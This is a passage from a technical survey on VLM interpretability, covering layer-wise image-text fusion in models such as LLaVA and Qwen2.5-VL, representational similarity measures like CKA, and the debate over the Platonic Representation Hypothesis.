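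All these comparisons of image and text prompts use the last position, where image and text align in the middle layers in LLaVA. The model's visual tokens resemble text most in the late layers, as the studies with text SAEs also found. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the researchers averaged the last 173 visual tokens of each image and compared them with the average caption token from the same part of the network. The imbalance was 0.33 in layers 6 to 17 and 0.14 in layers 18 to 32. Instruction tuning mainly affected the middle layers, where it lowered the imbalance from 0.47 to 0.33, and left the imbalance in the late layers almost unchanged.

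### Training only the middle layers

If the middle layers do the combining, training them alone should be enough. To test this, the researchers repeated instruction tuning for two models whose developers had released the code and data. They updated only the middle layers of the backbone in one version, and only the remaining layers and the input and output tables in the other. The scores below are percentages of the same model's score when every layer is trained.

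| | LLaVA-1.5-7B, layers 6–16 | LLaVA-1.5-7B, other layers | OneVision-1.5-4B, layers 8–25 | OneVision-1.5-4B, other layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 98.2 | 92.5 | 101.2 | 98.5 |
| Open questions | 100.2 | 95.0 | 99.1 | 95.0 |
| Choosing the right caption | 101.1 | 95.1 | 100.3 | 100.5 |
| Writing captions | 98.5 | 97.1 | 98.3 | 99.0 |
| All tests with images | 98.9 | 93.7 | 100.4 | 98.0 |
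| Text-only tests | 99.4 | 91.7 | 100.0 | 100.1 |

For LLaVA, updating the 11 middle layers worked better than updating the other 21. For OneVision, the difference was smaller, at 2.4 points, and updating the other layers worked slightly better on both caption tasks. One possible reason is that OneVision's developers trained the whole model on 85 million image-text pairs before instruction tuning. If the experiment started from that checkpoint, the backbone could already combine images and text, so the choice of layers to update would matter less.

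The last row of the table shows that training the outer layers also made LLaVA worse at text-only tests. Its score on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, fell from 60.5% to 41.9%. Some of the 5.2-point gap on image tests may therefore come from general damage to the language model.

Two other results suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. The researchers measured how much each benchmark depends on the image by the share of the score that four other VLMs lose without it. The advantage of training the middle layers tended to be larger on benchmarks that depend more on the image, with a rank correlation of about 0.5 in both models. General damage would not obviously produce that pattern. The researchers also trained blocks of eight consecutive layers at different depths, so that the number of layers was always the same. The best blocks were in the early-to-middle part of both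 networks and largely overlapped with the regions in the table.

### The same test with cross-attention

Llama 3.2 Vision 90B is the most independent check on the claim, since its language weights never changed during training on images. The paper's appendix reports that the model scored 103.5% of its normal average over seven benchmarks when the cross-attention layers outside layers 10 to 65 were switched off, and 39.5% when those inside that range were switched off instead. Moving the start of the range from layer 10 to layer 15 changed these figures to 99.8% and 44.6%.

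The outer cross-attention layers seem almost useless by themselves. The score with only these layers is 39.5%, while LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B scores about 45% of its normal average on the same seven benchmarks without an image.

The result supports the claim in a cross-attention model, but the range is wide, covering just over half of the model's 100 layers. It rules out the two ends of the network but gives little information about where in between the image matters. Across the five designs, the same function recurs in a broad region of the backbone. None of the seven models is native, and Chameleon may not fit the pattern.

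### From the image to the question to the answer

Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, traced the route information takes through four models of the LLaVA series with attention knockout. They used six types of question from GQA, with about 920 examples of each, and kept only those that a model answered correctly. They then blocked one route at a time in windows of nine layers and recorded how much the probability of the answer fell.

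In LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has 40 layers, they found three steps.

1. In roughly the first five layers, the question positions collect information from the whole image. Blocking this lowered the answer's probability by about 60% on average.
2. Around layer 10, the question positions collect information from the objects the question is about. Blocking this lowered the probability by about 21% in four of the six question types, and by less in the other two.
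3. In the middle layers, the last position collects the result from the question positions. Blocking this lowered the probability by up to 30% or so.

In the running example, the words of "What colour is the cat?" would first pick up the general content of the photograph, then the cat's colour. The last position would then get "black" from those words. Logit lens results are consistent with this order. At the last position, the correct answer appears around the middle of the network starting with a lowercase letter, which later layers capitalise.

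Blocking the direct route from the image to the last position made little difference, except for a slight effect on open questions about attributes. Three of the other question types name the possible answers, as in "wood or metal?", so the image only has to mark one of the words already in the question. Open questions don't name the possible answers, which may explain the exception. Neo and colleagues also used open questions when they concluded that the last position takes object information directly from the image in LLaVA, so the route may depend on the type of question as well as on the model.

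The two studies measured different things, which may explain why the first step seems to contradict the layer-skipping result, in which removing the image from the first six layers reduced performance by less than 10%. If the probability of "black" falls by 60%, from 0.9 to 0.36, "black" may still be the most likely word, and a benchmark would then still count the answer as correct. The studies also covered different layers, since a nine-layer window centred on layer 4 extends beyond the first six layers to layer 8, where LLaVA-1.5-7B is most sensitive. Model size could also matter, as Zhang and colleagues found less of this early flow in LLaVA-1.5-7B than in the 13B model.

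The study reports the same order of events in all four models, but the models are close relatives. All four use the same CLIP encoder. Two use the same Vicuna 7B backbone, one uses Vicuna 13B, and only the fourth, which uses Llama 3 8B, has a backbone from a different generation. The order therefore recurs within one family, and the study can't show whether it holds elsewhere. In Chameleon, the end-of-image token comes between the image and the question, so the order doesn't describe that model well.

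### Where the image starts to affect the answer

A more varied set of models appears in the work of Long, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Language Prior of LVLMs by Contrasting Chain-of-Embedding*. They ran each question with and without its image and measured the cosine distance between the two activations at the last position, layer by layer. They then split the questions into those where removing the image changed the model's answer ($D_{\text{VT}}$) and those where it didn't ($D_{\text{T}}$). The quantity of interest is the gap between the two groups' average distances,

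$$\text{gap}_\ell = \bar{d}_\ell(D_{\text{VT}}) - \bar{d}_\ell(D_{\text{T}}).$$

Across ten VLMs and six datasets, this gap stayed near zero in the early layers and then widened. Within a model, it began to widen at about the same layer on every dataset, for example between layers 18 and 20 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and between layers 20 and 22 in Gemma-3-4B.

A layer like this had to exist because of how the groups were formed. If removing the image changes the answer, the activations at the last position must differ by the end of the network. The interesting results are the layer where the gap opens and how little that layer depends on the dataset. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on a test built to mislead models that ignore the image, the distance after this layer also correlated much more strongly with whether the model answered correctly (rank correlation 0.72) than the distance before it did (0.15).

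Long and colleagues give one layer for each of 11 models, including two larger versions of Gemma 3. Dividing each layer's number by the total number of layers in its model gives the normalised depth.

| Model | Layers | Gap opens at layer | Normalised depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 32 | 9 | 28% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 40 | 12 | 30% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna-7B | 32 | 12 | 38% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 28 | 15 | 54% |
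| Eagle2.5-8B | 28 | 15 | 54% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 48 | 26 | 54% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 62 | 35 | 56% |
| InternVL3-8B | 28 | 16 | 57% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | 20 | 59% |
| SmolVLM | 24 | 15 | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28 | 18 | 64% |

Normalised depth is consistent within the Gemma 3 family, at 54% to 59%, even though the layer numbers run from 20 to 35. It varies more across families, where the models fall into two groups, with three at 28% to 38% and eight at 54% to 64%.

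The three early models use Vicuna or Llama 3.1 as their backbone, so the backbone could explain the split. Training could also explain it, since Llama 3.2 Vision's developers never updated its language weights and the two LLaVA models had only brief instruction tuning by current standards. The connector type is a less likely explanation, because Llama 3.2 Vision uses cross-attention and still falls next to LLaVA-1.5. The layer-skipping results are consistent with this, since LLaVA's most sensitive layers came earlier than those of a model built on Qwen3.

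These numbers are approximate. Long and colleagues picked the layers by eye from the curves, and an automatic rule they also tried put Gemma-3-4B at layer 16 instead of 20. Their paper also gives two different layer counts for Gemma-3-4B and for InternVL3-8B. With the other counts, these two models would be at 67% and 50%, still in the later group.

The transition recurs across models and is stable within each one, but its depth varies by more than a factor of two between models. It marks something narrower than the point where image and text first meet. The method covers only the last position, so it can't detect image information that has reached the words of the question but not yet the last position.

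### Models that share a backbone

LLaVA-OneVision-7B, one of these 11 models, has the same Qwen2-7B backbone as Qwen2-VL-7B. If both VLMs start to use the image at a similar depth, the similarity may come from Qwen2, for instance because the last position in the text model already gathered information from the prompt in those layers. A match between these two models would therefore be weak evidence that VLMs in general start to use the image at that depth.

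The same problem may affect other rows of the table. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, InternVL3-8B, Eagle2.5-8B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B all have 28 layers and vectors of length 3,584, the same as Qwen2-7B. These matching shapes are a reason to check for a common origin, though they don't prove one. If we count these four as one family, Gemma 3 as another and the two Vicuna models as a third, the 11 models form five families, with Llama 3.2 Vision and SmolVLM as the other two.

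Models with similar names can also have different backbones. LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, used in the layer-skipping experiments, has a different backbone from LLaVA-OneVision-7B, so results for one shouldn't be counted as a replication in the other.

Comparing related models is more useful when their results differ, because the parts they share can't explain the difference. LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna-7B have the same encoder and backbone, but the gap opens at layer 9 in one and layer 12 in the other. The remaining possible explanations are image resolution, training data and the imprecision of picking layers by eye.

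### How much the answer depends on both inputs together

All the methods so far locate the image's influence. Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026), in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, measured what kind of influence it is. If $X_1$ is the image, $X_2$ the text and $Y$ the model's answer, the information that the two inputs provide about the answer splits into four parts:

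$$I(X_1, X_2; Y) = R + U_1 + U_2 + S.$$

$R$ is information that either input provides on its own, $U_1$ comes only from the image, and $U_2$ comes only from the text. $S$, the synergy, is available only from the two together. "What colour is the cat?" should produce high synergy, because neither the question nor the photograph determines the answer alone. The estimates come from running each model on multiple-choice questions with both inputs, then with noise in place of the image or the text.

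The analysis included 26 models from 11 families, but its layer-by-layer part was run on only six models from three families. Two of those six, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, were left out because the logit lens, which this part relies on, gave no meaningful predictions in their intermediate layers. In the other four, synergy appeared in the middle-to-late layers and often dipped before jumping in the last layer. The text-only part $U_2$ grew until the second-to-last layer and then dropped sharply, except in InternVL3-2B, where it didn't drop.

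The broad order may well recur across models, but the jump in the last layer is probably not evidence of where image and text fuse. Xiu and colleagues interpret it as a decisive fusion in that layer, which would be hard to reconcile with the layer-skipping results, where removing the image from the last layers did no harm. A simpler explanation is that the jump comes from the logit lens. In the layer-skipping study, the answer could be decoded with a linear probe about halfway through the network, but with the logit lens only later, because it was not yet in a form that the output vocabulary matrix could decode. The estimation method could also sharpen the jump, because it treats a prediction as pure guessing whenever the answer options receive too little total probability.

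The comparison of whole models is stronger evidence because it doesn't need the logit lens, and it shows more variation than agreement. Answers from Qwen2-VL, Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL2.5 and InternVL3 had high synergy, whereas Gemma 3 and Cambrian relied more on the text. On MMBench, synergy was 1.11 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.17 for Gemma-3-4B. These patterns were similar across four datasets, although Xiu and colleagues excluded InstructBLIP and Fuyu as outliers.

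Synergy also seems to reflect how much a model uses the image. Removing the images from MMBench questions reduced accuracy more in models with higher synergy (rank correlation 0.81).

In Long and colleagues' table, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Gemma-3-4B start to use the image at similar relative depths, 64% and 59%. Models that are similar in this respect can still differ greatly in how they use the image. In one example, both correctly identified Massachusetts on a map, but Qwen2.5-VL's answer had high synergy and Gemma's had none. The text alone had made Gemma favour Vermont, and the image overrode that preference.

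Xiu and colleagues also measured synergy in LLaVA-1.5 during training. It stayed low while only the connector was being trained and rose once instruction tuning began, which fits the finding that instruction tuning changes the middle layers. However, a model trained only on captions may not yet be able to answer with the letter of an option, and the method would also measure this as a lack of synergy.

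### What recurred and what varied

The table lists these results alongside three from earlier sections. In most rows, the same functions appear in roughly the same order across models, but the exact layers and components vary.

| Finding | Study | Models tested | What recurred | What varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image and text combine mainly in the middle layers | *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* | Seven models, five designs, none native | A function, in a broad region | The most sensitive layers (25% to 44% of depth in three models); whether a separate stage of image processing comes first |
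| Training only the middle layers is enough | The same | LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B | A function, in a broad region | The advantage over training the other layers (5.2 and 2.4 points) |
| Information moves from image to question to last position | Zhang and colleagues | Four LLaVA-series models with one encoder | An order of events | The strength of the first step; the direct route, by type of question |
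| The image starts to affect the last position at a stable layer | Long and colleagues | Ten VLMs, plus two larger Gemma 3 models | A transition that is stable across datasets | Its depth (28% to 64%) |
| Synergy appears in the middle-to-late layers | Xiu and colleagues | Four models from three families | A rough order | The amount of synergy, by family; the final drop in $U_2$ |
| A few attention heads locate the object in the text | Kang and colleagues | Ten self-attention VLMs | A function | Which heads, and in which layers |
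| Image and text circuits are interchangeable at the question and answer positions | Nikankin and colleagues | Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral 12B, Gemma 3 12B | A function | The best layers for back-patching |
| Visual tokens at the input resemble text from later layers | Krojer and colleagues | Nine purpose-built VLMs and six off-the-shelf ones | A rough order | Which layer's text they resemble (from about 4 to 16) |

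## How to tell a universal mechanism from a model-specific one

A finding can recur in several VLMs because VLMs in general work that way, because the models share a backbone, or because the same method produces the same error in each. To rule out the last two explanations, researchers have to choose the models carefully, compare like with like, and know how much a result varies by chance.

### Three ways to choose models

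The easiest approach is to repeat a study on models that developers have already released, as *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* did with seven VLMs. Because such models differ in many ways at once, a finding that holds in all of them suggests that none of those differences matters much. If the finding fails in some models, any of the differences could be the cause. One well-measured failure still refutes a claim about all VLMs, even if nobody knows why it happened.

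Another method is to retrain a model with one design choice changed. Liu, Zhang and colleagues did this by putting matched CLIP and DINO encoders into LLaVA-1.5. Any difference larger than chance must come from the encoder's training objective. But the result applies only to that setting, and the encoder might matter more with a different backbone.

A grid addresses this by combining every option for one choice with every option for another, as in the nine models of Krojer and colleagues. The compute needed grows quickly, since two options for each of the five design differences would require $2^5 = 32$ models. Krojer and colleagues limited the compute by training only the connectors, so their results don't cover what happens when developers also tune the backbone.

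### A worked example with two encoders and two backbones

Suppose a team builds four VLMs from two encoders and two backbones and trains them all in the same way. For each model, it records the normalised depth at which a probe at the last position can first read the colour of the cat. These numbers are invented:

| | Vicuna | Qwen2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 40% | 50% | 45% |
| DINOv2 | 44% | 66% | 55% |
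| Average | 42% | 58% | |

The main effect of the encoder is the difference between the row averages, and the main effect of the backbone is the difference between the column averages:

$$E = 55 - 45 = 10, \qquad B = 58 - 42 = 16.$$

On average, then, DINOv2 delays the colour by 10 percentage points and Qwen2 delays it by 16. The interaction measures whether the encoder's effect depends on the backbone:

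$$I = (66 - 50) - (44 - 40) = 12.$$

Switching to DINOv2 lowers performance by 16 points with Qwen2 but only 4 with Vicuna. A team that retrained only the Vicuna model would conclude that the encoder hardly matters.

Now suppose that only two of these models exist, CLIP with Vicuna and DINOv2 with Qwen2. The gap between them is $66 - 40 = 26$ points, which is the sum of the two main effects:

$$E + B = 26.$$

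This is one equation with two unknowns. The encoder could account for all 26 points, the backbone could, or the encoder could contribute −5 points and the backbone 31. Testing the two models on more photographs would make the figure of 26 more precise but wouldn't show how much of it comes from each component. If the released models had been the other two, the gap would have been $B - E = 6$ points, so the apparent importance of "design" depends on which pair was released.

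Interactions of this size occur in practice. In the Idefics2 experiments, for example, tuning helped the model with visual tokens far more than the one with cross-attention.

Chance also affects the four cells. Suppose that retraining any of the models with different random seeds gives results with a standard deviation of about 3 points. Each main effect then also has a standard deviation of 3 points, but the interaction has a standard deviation of 6 because it adds up the errors of all four cells without averaging them. The encoder effect of 10 would be fairly secure, while the interaction of 12 would be only two standard deviations from zero. Four training runs per cell would halve both standard deviations.

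### When controlled training shrank the differences

*Multimodal Pretraining Unmasked* (2020) examined an early case of apparent architecture differences among five models built on BERT. VL-BERT, VisualBERT and UNITER are single-stream models, which process image regions and words in one sequence. ViLBERT and LXMERT are dual-stream models, which keep them in two sequences linked by cross-attention. ViLBERT's developers had reported that two streams work better, and UNITER's had found the opposite. But the five models also differed in their training datasets, which ranged from 3 to 10 million image-text pairs, and in their objectives and settings.

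The researchers rebuilt all five models in one code base, where a dual-stream layer is a single-stream layer with parts of its attention matrix switched off. They trained each model on the same 2.77 million pairs, with the same objectives and settings. VQAv2 scores now ranged from 67.1% to 68.8%. After repeating the training ten times per model, the researchers found a significant difference between one stream and two on only one of five measures, finding the right caption for a photograph.

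LXMERT trained poorly in the common setup, so the researchers left it out of this comparison, and ViLBERT was the only dual-stream model. The test therefore can't distinguish the effect of having two streams from the effect of anything else peculiar to ViLBERT.

The five models still differed significantly from one another on every measure, although the three single-stream models were now identical except for the layer that turns image regions and words into vectors. VisualBERT, whose version of this layer leaves out the position of each region, scored 69.7% on RefCOCO+, a test of finding a described object, while UNITER scored 71.9%. So this layer, which had received little attention, mattered more than the design choice the papers had argued about.

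The repeated runs also show that a single run can be misleading. LXMERT's first run scored 10 points below its average on caption retrieval, and anyone comparing models on that run alone would have attributed a chance drop to the architecture. These results are all task scores, so they don't show whether the models' internal mechanisms also become more similar under equal training.

### What seven successes out of seven can prove

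Suppose that a finding holds in all of the seven VLMs in which researchers look for it. If it fails in a fraction $p$ of VLMs, and the seven are independent random draws, the chance of seeing no failure is $(1-p)^7$. The largest $p$ that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^7 = 0.05 \quad \Rightarrow \quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/7} \approx 0.35.$$

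So the finding could still fail in about a third of VLMs. Lowering the bound to 10% would take 29 successes in a row, and 5% would take 59.

Released models aren't independent draws, so the true bound is higher than the number of models implies. If the seven models represent five designs and we count each design once, the bound rises to 45%. For four models from one family, such as the LLaVA models of Zhang and colleagues, the bound is 53% if we count them separately and 95% if we count them as one draw. The right count is between one and four, but there is no agreed way to calculate it.

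The models also aren't a random sample. Researchers pick open models that are popular and easy to run, so the bound doesn't apply to closed models or future designs. The bound also depends on a clear definition of success. Many results would count as successes for a claim as vague as "in the middle layers". A better test would specify the range of layers before anyone looks at the new model.

### Comparing the representations of two models

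To compare two networks layer by layer, researchers must decide which layers correspond. They usually match layers by normalised depth, but this can pair layers that have different functions. For example, Long and colleagues found that the image starts to affect the last position before half depth in LLaVA-1.5-7B but after half depth in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Researchers can instead compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and look for the best match.

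That requires a similarity measure that works for vectors of different lengths. Nearest-neighbour overlap is the simplest. The researcher runs the same $n$ inputs through models $A$ and $B$ and finds the $k$ nearest neighbours of each input $i$ in each model. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|\mathcal{N}_k^A(i) \cap \mathcal{N}_k^B(i)|}{k}.$$

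If four of the ten photographs closest to the black cat photograph in LLaVA-1.5 are also among its ten closest in Pixtral, the black cat photograph contributes 0.4. Two unrelated models would score $k/(n-1)$ on average, which is about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses all the pairwise similarities instead of just the closest neighbours. Let $X$ be the $n \times d_x$ matrix of activations from one model and $Y$ the $n \times d_y$ matrix from the other, after subtracting the mean from each column. The tables $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$ then show how similar each model makes every pair of inputs, and linear CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables:

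$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij} K_{ij} L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij} L_{ij}^2}} = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F\, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}.$$

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is 1 if the two sets of activations differ only by a rotation and a change of scale. Like neighbour overlap, CKA is symmetric, so it can't show that one model's activations contain all the information in the other's and more. The information imbalance can show this, so the study of seven VLMs used it as its main measure.

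CKA has a serious flaw, which Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, worked out in detail. One would expect unrelated activations to score 0, but even independent random vectors have some correlation by accident, and these accidents add up over all pairs of dimensions. If $C = X^\top Y/(n-1)$ is the table of covariances, then for independent vectors with unit variance

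$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert C \rVert_F^2 = \frac{d_x d_y}{n-1}.$$

If two models' activations for $n$ images were random vectors of length $d$, their CKA would be roughly $d/(n+d)$. With LLaVA-1.5's 4,096 dimensions and 1,024 images, two unrelated models would score about 0.8. Real activations vary mostly along far fewer directions, so the inflation is usually smaller, but wide models still tend to get higher CKA scores than narrow ones.

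Searching for the best pair of layers also biases the score upward. LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B have $32 \times 28 = 896$ layer pairs, and the highest of 896 scores will be high partly by luck.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both problems by shuffling. They mix up the order of the inputs in one model, so that the cat in one model lines up with, say, a bus in the other, and recompute the score. After 200 shuffles they take a threshold $\tau$ that unrelated representations exceed at most 5% of the time, and rescale the real score $s$ (for a measure with a maximum of 1):

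$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\, 0\right).$$

If a study reports the best of many layer pairs, each shuffle has to repeat the whole search for the best pair, and correcting each pair separately is not enough.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

If separately trained networks ended up with the same representations, most worries about transfer would go away. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that networks with different objectives, data and modalities "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality".

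Huh and colleagues found that, among 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks had more similar representations. They also compared vision models with language models trained only on text, using images and captions from Wikipedia, and found that better language models shared more nearest neighbours with the vision models. They suggested that representations become more similar because fewer of them can solve many tasks than can solve a few, larger models are better at finding them, and training favours simple solutions. They also proved that, in an idealised world, certain models that learn which observations occur together would learn the same similarities from images as from text. The proof assumes that every event corresponds to exactly one image and one text, so neither can contain information that the other lacks.

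"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" acknowledges a weakness in its empirical evidence. The highest overlap it reports between a vision model and a language model is 0.16 out of 1, and it leaves open whether that indicates strong or poor agreement.

Later work has mostly narrowed the claim. When Gröger and colleagues applied their correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between ability and neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on how inputs are arranged overall, and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

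*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) questions how much shared nearest neighbours reveal about the similarity between models. Among 1,024 images, the ten nearest neighbours are the nearest 1%, and the closest match to a black cat may be some other animal because the set contains nothing closer. With millions of images, the closest match in a vision model can be a cat in the same pose, while the closest match in a language model is a caption about the same breed. Enlarging the set from 1,024 to 15 million reduced the overlap between DINOv2 and a language model from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger sets, so set size alone can't explain the drop. The overlap between image and text stayed stable when the number of neighbours grew along with the set, which indicates that the two kinds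 of model share broad categories but not finer distinctions.

The disagreement about neighbours therefore seems to be mostly about what counts as "local". *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) offers a similar diagnosis. It ranks the possible criteria for agreement by strength and places the Platonic claim near the strongest and the neighbour evidence for it near the weakest.

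Researchers also disagree about whether language models become more similar to vision models as they improve. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that, among recent ones, those that score higher on reasoning and knowledge tests are no more similar to vision models. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) found that similarity still increases as newer models improve if the captions are clean and informative. Both report that a language model and a vision model are much less similar than two models of the same modality.

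*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) defends the hypothesis by giving conditions under which models trained on different modalities learn the same representation up to a rotation. Both models must train on pairs of observations that relate the same states of the world. The paper's text encoder, with 109 million parameters, matched vision models better than language models 660 times its size did, and the paper concludes that next-token prediction is an inefficient way to reach agreement. Since the language backbones of VLMs learn by next-token prediction, this defence gives little reason to expect full convergence in VLMs.

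Two objections are philosophical. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) argues that Huh and colleagues never make clear what models are converging to, because a probability distribution over events isn't a representation. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that measured agreement may partly reflect chance correlations rather than a shared understanding of reality. The shuffling correction partly addresses the second objection, but it can't distinguish agreement that reflects the world from agreement that comes from similar training data.

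For someone comparing VLMs, the same-modality results are more useful than the debate about image and text. Koepke and colleagues gave six language models captions of ImageNet photographs and compared the distances between captions within each class. Across model families, the rank correlations were between 0.94 and 0.98. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues failed to map Kimi's embedding table onto Qwen3's with a linear layer, but this does not necessarily contradict the caption result, because they compared the vectors of single vocabulary entries before any processing, whereas Koepke and colleagues compared relations between whole captions. Findings about which inputs are close together may therefore transfer between backbones even when findings about what a particular direction means, such as "cat", do not.

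Similar representations don't guarantee similar computation, or vice versa. Koepke and colleagues cite two 2025 studies, one by Smith and colleagues and one by Kumar and colleagues, in which networks matched in function but not in their internal representations.

### Which features do models share?

A single similarity score doesn't reveal what two models have in common. SAE features can, but separately trained SAEs produce separate lists of features. Joint training gets around this by using one list for several models. In a typical version, each model $m$ has its own encoder and decoder matrices, and features computed from one model's activation have to reconstruct the others' activations for the same image:

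$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{(A)} h^{(A)} + b^{(A)}\big), \qquad \hat{h}^{(m)} = W_{\text{dec}}^{(m)} f \quad \text{for every model } m.$$

When a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained on activations from both LLaVA-1.5 and Pixtral, a feature that helps reconstruct both models' activations may represent something the models share, while one that helps only with Pixtral's may be specific to Pixtral. However, the SAE can learn only a limited number of features and its training loss favors shared ones, so it may miss a rare feature that only one model has.

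Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, point out that such methods become cumbersome with many models, because researchers have to align the models' activation spaces and match thousands of features. They wanted to compare 162 vision models, so they started from similarities instead. For each model they computed a table $S$ of the similarities between 22,248 photographs of objects and approximated it with 50 non-negative dimensions:

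$$S \approx W W^\top, \qquad W \ge 0.$$

Each column of $W$ gives every photograph a weight, so a column might give high weights to animals or to red things. Because all models saw the same photographs, the columns are directly comparable. Mahner and colleagues matched the dimensions of each pair of models one to one and defined the universality of dimension $k$ in model $m$ as its average match in the other $M - 1$ models:

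$$U(m,k) = \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m' \ne m} \cos^2\big(w_{m,k},\, w_{m',\pi(k)}\big),$$

where $\pi(k)$ is the matching dimension. They also subtracted the agreement expected by chance, again by shuffling photographs.

The scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. People who looked at the top photographs of each dimension found 78% of the least universal dimensions uninterpretable, but only 4% of the most universal ones. Eighty percent of the most universal dimensions grouped photographs by meaning, either alone or together with appearance. So in vision models, a finding about how a network represents cats is more likely to transfer than one about how it represents a shade of red cloth. But removing a universal dimension did no more damage to the reconstruction of a model's similarity table than removing a specific one, so the specific dimensions are not just noise.

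Mahner and colleagues also ran controlled comparisons, and conclude that differences in architecture, objective and training data don't explain universality. The evidence is reasonable for architecture, since 64 models trained on the same ImageNet task showed no significant effect. It doesn't support the conclusion for the objective, because among 23 networks with the same architecture and images but different training tasks, the type of task accounted for about 60% of the variation in universality. A comparison of CLIP with image-only training found no significant difference, but it had only nine models and an estimated effect of 38%, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

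The study covers only the second-to-last layer of vision models, not whole VLMs, and many of the models were trained on ImageNet. Removing whole families of models changed the ranking only moderately (rank correlation 0.83), which makes it less likely that a few groups of related models produced the result.

### Variation within one model

When Mahner and colleagues repeated the decomposition of the same model from different random starting points, the dimensions matched with a median score of 0.84. The realistic maximum for a universality score was therefore about 0.84 rather than 1, and the highest score, 0.54, was 64% of that maximum.

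This check matters even more for SAEs. In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-Language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs with 4,096 features on four encoders: CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and AIMv2. They then retrained the SAEs on the same encoders with new random seeds and paired the features of the two runs by the cosine similarity of their directions. The average similarity was 0.16 across all pairs, but 0.92 for the 512 most heavily used features, which carry 99% of the total activation. Changing the proportion of images to text in the SAE's training data also changed the rare features but left the heavily used ones much the same.

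Two SAEs trained on CLIP have an average match no better than 0.16, so a researcher who gets 0.16 between an SAE trained on CLIP and one trained on SigLIP can't conclude from that score that the encoders represent images differently. Papadimitriou and colleagues trained separate SAEs for each encoder, so their figures don't show how many features the four encoders share, but they do provide the baseline that any such comparison needs.

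The study by Papadimitriou and colleagues also contains a finding that recurs because of the method. In all four encoders, nearly all of the heavily used features were active only for images or only for text, yet many of these features had directions that barely distinguished images from text. The researchers explain this by the sparse autoencoder (SAE)'s rule of keeping only the strongest few features for each input. If a feature responds slightly more to images, the rule may select it for images and never for text. An artefact like this would appear in every model to which researchers apply the same kind of SAE, so repeating the study on more models would only make it look more universal.

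A comparison of VLMs therefore needs several baselines. Rerunning the analysis on the same model shows how much the method's results vary. Retraining the model with a new seed shows how much they vary between training runs, as it did with LXMERT. Krojer and colleagues' comparison of two models that differ only in their seed is one of the few such checks for VLMs. Developers rarely release more than one training run of a large model, so outsiders often can't measure this variation. Testing different photographs and questions, however, takes few resources.

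### Stitching and swapping

Similarity measures compare activations without asking whether the rest of the network could use them. Model stitching tests this directly. The researcher runs model $f$ up to layer $k$, converts its activations with a trained layer $h(x) = Ax + b$, and feeds them into the later layers of model $g$:

$$F = g_{>k'} \circ h \circ f_{\le k}.$$

If $F$ performs nearly as well as $g$, then $f$'s activations contain the information $g$'s later layers need, and a simple conversion makes it usable. Huh and colleagues describe a 2015 study that stitched an object-recognition network together with a place-recognition network. The combined network performed well, and early layers were more interchangeable than later ones. Later studies stitched networks trained with labels to networks trained without them, and connected a text encoder for one language to a decoder for another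 without training a conversion layer.

The first stage of LLaVA's training updates only the connector, which makes it a kind of stitching experiment. Its success shows that Vicuna can use CLIP's features. It doesn't show that CLIP and Vicuna compute the same things, and a connector with millions of weights may do some of the computation itself. A useful control is to stitch in an untrained network. If performance is still good, it comes from the connector or the later layers.

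Stitching two complete VLMs is hard. A matrix $A$ that maps from Qwen2-VL-7B to Pixtral 12B would have $5{,}120 \times 3{,}584$ weights, about 18 million. The visual tokens also don't correspond one to one, because Qwen2-VL merges patches and Pixtral doesn't, and the text tokens differ because the models split text differently. Models with the same patch grid and tokenizer are much easier to stitch, but they are also the most likely to be related.

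Swapping parts of circuits, as Nikankin and colleagues did within single models, tests function more directly. The practical equivalent across models is to run the same intervention in each and compare how it changes the answers.

| Method | What a positive result shows | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
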